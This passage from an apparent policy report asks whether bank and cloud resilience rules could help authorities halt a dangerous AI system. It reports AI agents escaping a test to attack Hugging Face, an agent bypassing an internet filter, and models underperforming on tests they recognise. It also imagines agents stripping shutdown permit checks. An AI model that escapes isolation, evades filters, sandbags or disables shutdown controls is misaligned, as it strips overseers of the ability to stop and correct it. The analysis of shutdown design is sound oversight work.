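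The courts took almost as long as the 180-day phase-out. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside Hegseth's designation under one statute. According to National Law Review, the judge found that the law applied only to sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not to a company enforcing its contract in good faith. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another statute. The majority held that this law covered Anthropic's training of limits into Claude, whatever the company's motives.

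Both rulings can stand because the two laws define the risk differently. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The 180 days had ended about four weeks earlier, so the removal was apparently unfinished.

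The Pentagon was a customer leaving a supplier over the terms of use, and it could tolerate six more months of Claude. If Claude had been breaking into military systems, the Pentagon would have had to switch it off at once and do without it during the certification and retraining. The case is therefore better evidence of how deeply a model can become embedded in less than a year than of how fast an authority could stop one.

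### OpenAI's pauses in training and internal use

OpenAI's pauses were much easier for customers because they mostly affected models and work inside the company. After finding that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI tightened its controls. In August it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. This was reinforcement learning to prepare the models for release, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It was still able to begin releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

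A second pause followed in September. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" (inference means running a finished model) for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

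The ban on tool use matters because finished models could still have acted inside the company if OpenAI had only halted training. OpenAI's wording was broad enough to affect customers' tools too, but the press described the measure as a pause in training, and OpenAI did not withdraw ChatGPT. The company said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

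These pauses suggest that a developer can stop training for weeks when its managers want to. They are weaker evidence that an outsider could force a stop or verify one. OpenAI chose what to pause, when to pause it and what evidence would justify resuming. In a drill, the authority would need its own access to the computing records to confirm that the chips were idle and that no internal team had kept an agent running.

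### The CrowdStrike and Amazon outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its intrusion-detection software. The computers crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this protected only the machines that had not yet installed it. Technicians had to repair many of the others by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Six days after the update, about 97 per cent of the Windows machines with CrowdStrike's software were back online.

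The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Tully and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, found interrupted network services at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined. More than a fifth of the interrupted services directly affected patient care. CrowdStrike rejected the study's conclusions. The researchers measured whether services were online and did not count patients who were harmed.

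Customers hit by the same fault recovered at very different speeds. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its system for assigning crews could not catch up with the backlog. American Airlines was close to normal within about a day. Delta blamed CrowdStrike for losses of $500 million, while CrowdStrike said Delta's own systems and decisions had prolonged the disruption. An authority planning to halt a model should therefore not rely on the supplier's size alone to estimate the damage, because the length of a disruption can also depend on how well each customer has prepared.

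CrowdStrike's failure also points to a risk in the shutdown command itself. A command to shut down A2 would reach thousands of servers at once, much like the faulty update. An error in it might also disable A1, which Arden's customers need as a fallback. Arden could try the command on ten servers before sending it to the rest, but in an emergency this would delay the shutdown by a few minutes, so it would be better to have done it in a drill.

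Amazon's cloud outage on 20 October 2025 began in its data centres in Northern Virginia. An automated system left an important database service without a valid internet address, so other programs could not find it. Amazon repaired the address in less than three hours, but its services took about 15 hours to fully recover. The system that manages new servers had too large a backlog to catch up until engineers limited incoming requests. Downdetector, a website where people report faults, received more than 17 million reports worldwide. In Britain, Lloyds Bank customers lost access to some services. Morrison Foerster notes that the outage affected numerous financial firms and showed how deeply British finance depends on a few suppliers.

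The 12 hours after the repair are the most useful part of this case for an AI drill. If Arden told all its customers to move to A1 at once, they might overwhelm the system that starts the servers, even if Arden owned enough servers. The staged plan avoids this by moving a tenth of the customers at a time. Arden would need to restart A2 in groups for the same reason.

Many of Amazon's customers waited for the same service to return, so a bank that got through those 15 hours has not shown that it could replace a model permanently. Neither company's officials had to resist pressure to restart a dangerous system, because the suppliers and their customers all wanted service restored.

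### The interruptions compared

| Case | What stopped | Notice | What replaced it | Who was hurt | Who pressed for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Public service of two new models | None for customers | Opus 4.8 and rivals' models | Customers and security researchers; no measured total | Anthropic, security leaders and the EU |
| Claude at the Pentagon, from February 2026 | One large customer's use, and its contractors' defence work | About six months | Models from OpenAI, xAI and Google | Military users who had to change their work, and Anthropic | Anthropic in court; some users hoped for a settlement |
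| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training | None needed for customers | Nothing needed | OpenAI, through delay | OpenAI had a commercial interest in resuming |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Little or none | Nothing needed for the halted training | OpenAI, and customers waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI had a commercial interest in resuming |
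| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | None | Manual work and unaffected machines | Airlines, hospitals, banks and their customers | CrowdStrike and everyone affected |
| Amazon cloud, October 2025 | Services that relied on one group of data centres | None | Other data centres for prepared customers; many waited | Banks, online businesses and their users | Amazon and everyone affected |

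## Where the bank and cloud rules do not fit a dangerous AI system

In most of the interruptions since 2024, the people in charge knew what to stop and had access to it. A harder case would be a developer whose most capable systems work only inside the company, improve quickly and sometimes act against the developer's wishes. Suppose Arden has finished training its third model, A3, and does not plan to sell it yet. Two thousand A3 agents write code, run experiments and help design the next model. Staff retrain A3 every week and have begun to find it getting around limits they set. Bank supervisors and cloud regulators did not write their rules with a system like A3 in mind.

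### Internal use that no customer sees

DORA and the British regime both start from services that a supplier sells to financial firms. A3 has no customers, so no bank would enter it in a register. Yet *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal systems may be more dangerous. Developers often run internal versions that comply with any request, and give them permissions no customer would get, such as starting a training run or changing experimental code. Internal systems also don't attract the complaints, press coverage and independent research that can alert a regulator to problems with a public product.

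AI laws cover part of the gap. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. But regulators do not receive the test results behind the summary, and neither law defines the "extensive" internal use that should prompt a review. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code and weights. But officials would first have to know that the system existed, and they could block only its release outside the company.

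It is unsettled whether the EU's AI Act covers models that developers use only internally, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides. The Act covers providers that put a system into service and systems whose output people use in the EU, but it excludes scientific research and testing before release. Kwon and Casper think using a model to speed up commercial development would not count as scientific research. Even if they are right, a developer owes the Commission a detailed report on a model only when it puts the model on the market.

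Internal models also change without a release that could prompt a new assessment. If one of A3's abilities doubled every month, it would be eight times stronger by the end of a quarter, even if no single week's retraining looked important.

Bank supervisors have long examined banks directly to check activities that customers cannot see. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it arrives. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal could do something similar at an AI developer, but they would have less to audit. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its equity, so a missing sum leaves a gap in the accounts. Mehta acknowledges that no such equation holds for an AI system's capability.

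Computing use is closer to the quantities that bank inspectors check. Suppose the developer Arden has 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. Over 30 days they can perform about 2 × 10^25 operations. If Arden's records account for only 1.2 × 10^25 and its electricity bill shows that the chips were busy all month, an inspector should ask what the other 8 × 10^24 or so were for. Someone would still have to examine the unrecorded work to find out. Mehta considers the objection that financial-style ratios could give false assurance because they would be estimates based on other estimates. Electricity readings are at least harder for a developer to dispute.

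### Warnings that come late

A bank in trouble usually shows some sign of it. Silicon Valley Bank lost its deposits in two days, but its published accounts had shown the fall in the value of its bonds for months. Investors also reprice a bank's shares and debt whenever they learn something new. Mehta lists the lack of such a signal for AI systems among the places where the Basel analogy fails. Investors can now trade Anthropic's shares, but a share price reflects expected profit, and a danger to outsiders might hardly affect it.

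The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how late a warning can arrive. OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated test and attacked the company between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI was affected too. OpenAI began investigating its own systems on 19 July and realised on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

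A regulator monitoring just OpenAI's products would have seen no sign of the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that a model used only for internal research was mainly responsible. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, staff had noticed and blocked related behaviour in May, before the breach, but the managers who handled a fault in early July did not realise what the agents' communications meant.

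*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control depends on a repeating loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensing fails if the indicators lag behind events, deciding fails if officials freeze, and intervening fails if they act at the wrong moment. People can therefore lose control without any AI system gaining it. Shutdown plans and stop orders mostly improve deciding and intervening. In July the sensing failed, so even a perfect shutdown plan would have been little use until OpenAI knew it needed one.

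Delay also raises the evidence needed to justify a stop. Suppose a harm of $1 trillion would build up evenly over ten days, and the authority learns of it after seven. A stop can then prevent only $300 billion of harm. If the stop costs $50 billion, the probability of harm needed to justify it rises from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent. If customers are prepared and the stop costs only $10 billion, the required probability is about 3 per cent, so preparation can offset some of the delay.

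Late detection is less serious where a stop costs so little that it needs very little proof. Suspending one internal test might cost $1 million. If the worst harm is $10 billion, the threshold for suspension is a 0.01 per cent chance of that harm, so software could suspend the test automatically whenever an agent made an unexplained connection. Sienicki and Sienicki note that automatic limits can take effect after a warning, before people understand the problem. A hundred false alarms a year would cost $100 million, which is worth paying if automatic suspension reduces the yearly chance of that harm by more than one percentage point. An authority could also use victims' reports. After Hugging Face's announcement, it could have told every developer running similar tests to check their records that day.

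### A system that works around its supervisor

Bank managers sometimes hide losses, but the loans themselves do not change when an examiner arrives, whereas an AI model might behave differently when it is tested. Mehta cites research in which frontier models deliberately underperformed on tests they recognised. A model could likewise stop promptly in every drill but not in an emergency. A developer's shutdown software could also be partly the work of the model it is supposed to stop, since Kwon and Casper cite Amodei's estimate that AI wrote about 90 per cent of Anthropic's internal code.

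Accounts of the July attack differ on why the models got past safeguards, which affects how much resistance an authority should expect when it tries to stop a system. OpenAI described the attack as a warning that capable agents could get past safeguards without human direction. Woodward and Rogoyski object to accounts of models "going rogue". They argue that the models pursued their assigned task by routes that nobody had closed, and that the fault lay with the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Their explanation is more hopeful, because organisations can practise isolating computer systems. But an agent that gets round a block to finish its task could be almost as hard to stop as one that is trying to survive.

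Finance has useful experience of dishonest insiders. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore hid losses of more than £800 million. He also ran the office that recorded his trades. Banks normally keep those jobs apart, and an AI developer could do the same. People who do not use A3 would write and test the shutdown software, and keep it on machines that A3 cannot reach. If Arden used another model to watch A3, that model should come from a different developer, since a model related to A3 might have the same fault. This separation would slow Arden down, and the delays would grow as A3 took over more of the company's work.

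### Copies that outlive the company

A stolen copy of an AI model's weights would still work after the developer had closed, whereas nobody can keep running a bank from a stolen copy of its files once a supervisor withdraws its licence. Copying Kimi K3's weights over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 19 minutes.

A thief still needs chips to run stolen weights, and many of the largest clusters belong to cloud companies that financial regulators already oversee. Legislators could require those companies to refuse to host a recalled model and to search for copies of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much broader draft treaty, which would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a monitored facility.

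The eight large chips needed to hold Kimi K3 would come close to that limit. Monitoring would therefore be much better at finding a company that served thousands of people from stolen weights than at finding one hidden copy, which may be all a criminal needs. If a copy has escaped, stopping Arden's own service might prevent nearly all the accidents A3 would cause but very little deliberate misuse, so the authority should estimate the two effects separately before deciding whether the stop is justified.

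### Harm that no central bank can reverse

A central bank can calm a banking panic with emergency loans, as the Federal Reserve did in March 2023. Mehta points out that no equivalent exists for a misaligned system that has begun to spread. Precautions therefore matter more for AI than they do in banking.

Even in banking, emergency loans give a sound bank time but cannot turn a bad loan into a good one. Repair teams, clean backups and spare communications could similarly give a country some time to recover from an AI incident, but they would not help with irreversible harm. They also must not depend on whatever has failed. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that look separate may rely on the same infrastructure and fail together.

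A central bank could still make it easier to order a stop. If a halted developer could not pay for its chips and its lenders ran short of cash, emergency loans could keep the trouble from spreading to sound banks. In the stopping rule, this lowers C, the cost of the stop, without changing H, the harm. But the promise of such loans might encourage banks to lend more freely to developers that are likely to be halted.

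### Governments that need the model

Officials may refuse to stop a model even when its customers could manage without it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and the Pentagon's slow removal of Claude showed how much military work can depend on one model. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, a defence ministry that relied on A3 to protect its networks and had no alternative would keep legal authority over the model but lose practical control of it.

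Fear of a foreign rival adds a cost that hospitals and banks cannot reduce. If L is the value that officials place on a lead they would lose, they will order a stop only when

p > (C + L)/H.

Suppose H is $1 trillion and L is $150 billion. Preparing customers might cut C from $50 billion to $10 billion, but this would lower the threshold only from 20 to 16 per cent. If L were zero, the same preparation would lower it from 5 to 1 per cent.

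L depends on how long the stop lasts. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If losing a six-month lead would cost $150 billion, a one-month stop would cost perhaps $25 billion, and the threshold for prepared customers would be 3.5 per cent. Officials may therefore accept a short, renewable stop even if they would refuse an indefinite one.

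Armed forces sometimes stop using equipment they consider essential. In October 2018, after a crash, the Pentagon temporarily grounded all its F-35 fighters to inspect their fuel tubes. It had other aircraft, and a faulty fighter endangers its own pilot. A defence ministry could similarly keep a second model or trained staff ready. The agency that orders a model stopped should not rely on that model. If the law exempts military use, the exemption should lapse after perhaps 30 days unless a minister renews it in writing.

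Allied governments could accidentally make the problem worse. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without their own frontier developers to negotiate guaranteed access, which is sensible after the sudden withdrawal of June 2026. But unless the guarantee includes an exception for safety, it would give the supplying government a diplomatic reason to leave a dangerous model running.

A government might also use its safety powers to punish a developer or force it to cooperate with intelligence services. Mehta would restrict by law what officials may do with safety reports, let courts review officials' decisions, and make the powers expire unless legislators renew them. Court review would have to be as quick as it is under Title II.

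### Reliable service and reliable termination

Resilience rules reward suppliers for staying available. The Bank of England's *PS16/24* lists eight operational requirements for critical third parties. Seven cover areas such as governance, cyber security and incident handling, and only the last covers ending a service. According to Conventus Law, a supplier with no suitable testing programme has 12 months from designation to run its first resilience tests. It could pass them without showing that it can switch the service off.

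Engineers usually meet such a test by adding spare copies. If one server fails, another starts automatically, and if a data centre fails, the work moves elsewhere. This could defeat a shutdown of A2, Arden's commercial model, because the software might treat the first stopped servers as a fault and start new copies in another country. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that redundancy can preserve essential services during a shutdown, but extra copies of the hazardous system make it harder to interrupt. Contracts can add to the problem, because a promise of 99.9 per cent availability allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, and a single ten-hour drill would break it.

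Other machines have to run reliably and stop reliably. In many lifts, a spring holds the brake on and electricity holds it off, so a power cut stops the lift. The equivalent for AI would be to protect the customer's service while making every model behind it replaceable. A rule for designated developers could require the following:

- Each critical service stays within its impact tolerance when any one model becomes unavailable.
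- The developer can stop a named model everywhere within an hour, including its spare copies.
- After a stop order, automatic backup systems may start only a different, approved model.
- Ordered stops and drills do not count as downtime, and failing a shutdown test costs at least as much as failing an availability test.

The British termination rule, the FCA's *CTPS 4.9 Requirement 8*, requires termination to be both "orderly" and "timely", but the two may conflict when a model is dangerous. A hospital would want two weeks to restart its old software, while the authority might be able to give it only an hour. The rule should therefore let the authority decide which takes priority.

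Arden could meet the one-hour limit with digital permits. Each A2 server would need a valid permit to run. Permits would last an hour, and each server would request a new one every ten minutes. If Arden stopped issuing permits, even a forgotten server would shut down within an hour. If the permit system broke by accident, Arden would have about 50 minutes to repair it before any customer lost service. Longer permits would make accidental outages less likely but let a dangerous model run for longer. A thief could remove the permit check from a stolen copy. An agent with enough access might also remove the check, so Arden would have to run it on equipment that its models cannot alter.

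### Orders that stop at the border

A large bank operates in many countries, so its supervisors meet in a college, usually led by its home-country supervisor, to share information and coordinate their work. For the global banks, the FSB's Key Attributes also call for crisis management groups, in which the home authority and the main foreign ones plan for the bank's failure. This cooperation can break down under pressure. In September 2008, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to rescue the banking group Fortis together, but within a week the Dutch government had bought the Dutch parts for itself.

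AI developers have no equivalent of a supervisory college, and the cloud rules offer only limited help across borders. A&O Shearman's *UK Regulators Finalize Rules on Critical Third Parties* notes that a designated supplier must give the regulators a British address for receiving documents, though the recipient no longer has to be a law firm or similar British body. An order delivered to that address may still have no force over servers abroad. The developer's home government has far more power, as the American order of June 2026 showed. Other countries can therefore lose access to a model they want to keep using, or be unable to stop one they think is dangerous.

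A college for a large AI developer could include its home authority, the countries where its models run and those whose hospitals or payment systems depend on it. Mengesha points to two useful precedents, the International Health Regulations, which set deadlines for reporting outbreaks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard classification of incidents, which saves countries from arguing over terms during a crisis. AI incidents are harder to classify because one incident can fall into several categories. For example, a cyberattack might also disable a biological laboratory's safety systems. The members could start by agreeing to warn each other of incidents within 24 hours and to enforce one another's 72-hour stop orders.

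Testing is probably the easiest part for countries to share. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the British and American institutes that assessed Kimi K3 published their joint findings a week after its launch. Mehta would follow the Basel Committee's example by having national authorities apply common international standards and accept each other's checks.

A college of allies would not remove the fear of falling behind China. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, so an agreement between the two would cover most of it. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that starts with those two countries. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold, and monitor those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues expect that if no other country joined, someone else would catch up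 in a couple of years. They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

### How much the rules help each kind of stop

| What stops | Help from bank and cloud rules | Most useful measures | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Most | Customers' fallbacks, staged withdrawal, drills | Too little spare capacity if leading models share a fault |
| The whole company | A good deal if its models are sound, much less if they are dangerous | Shutdown plan, bridge company, cash reserve | Copies of the weights |
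| A training run | Some | Cash reserve, records of computing | No clear power to order a halt, and fear of a rival |
| Internal use | Least | Security tests, inventory of agents | Nobody outside can see the use or clearly order it to end |

This order does not suit A3 well, because fallbacks for Arden's customers would not reveal what its internal agents were doing. But halting A3 should cause little disruption for anyone except Arden. Resident inspectors and a legal power over internal use would cost far less than preparing fallbacks for thousands of hospitals and banks. The authority should put both in place before Arden's engineers come to need A3 to keep the public service running.
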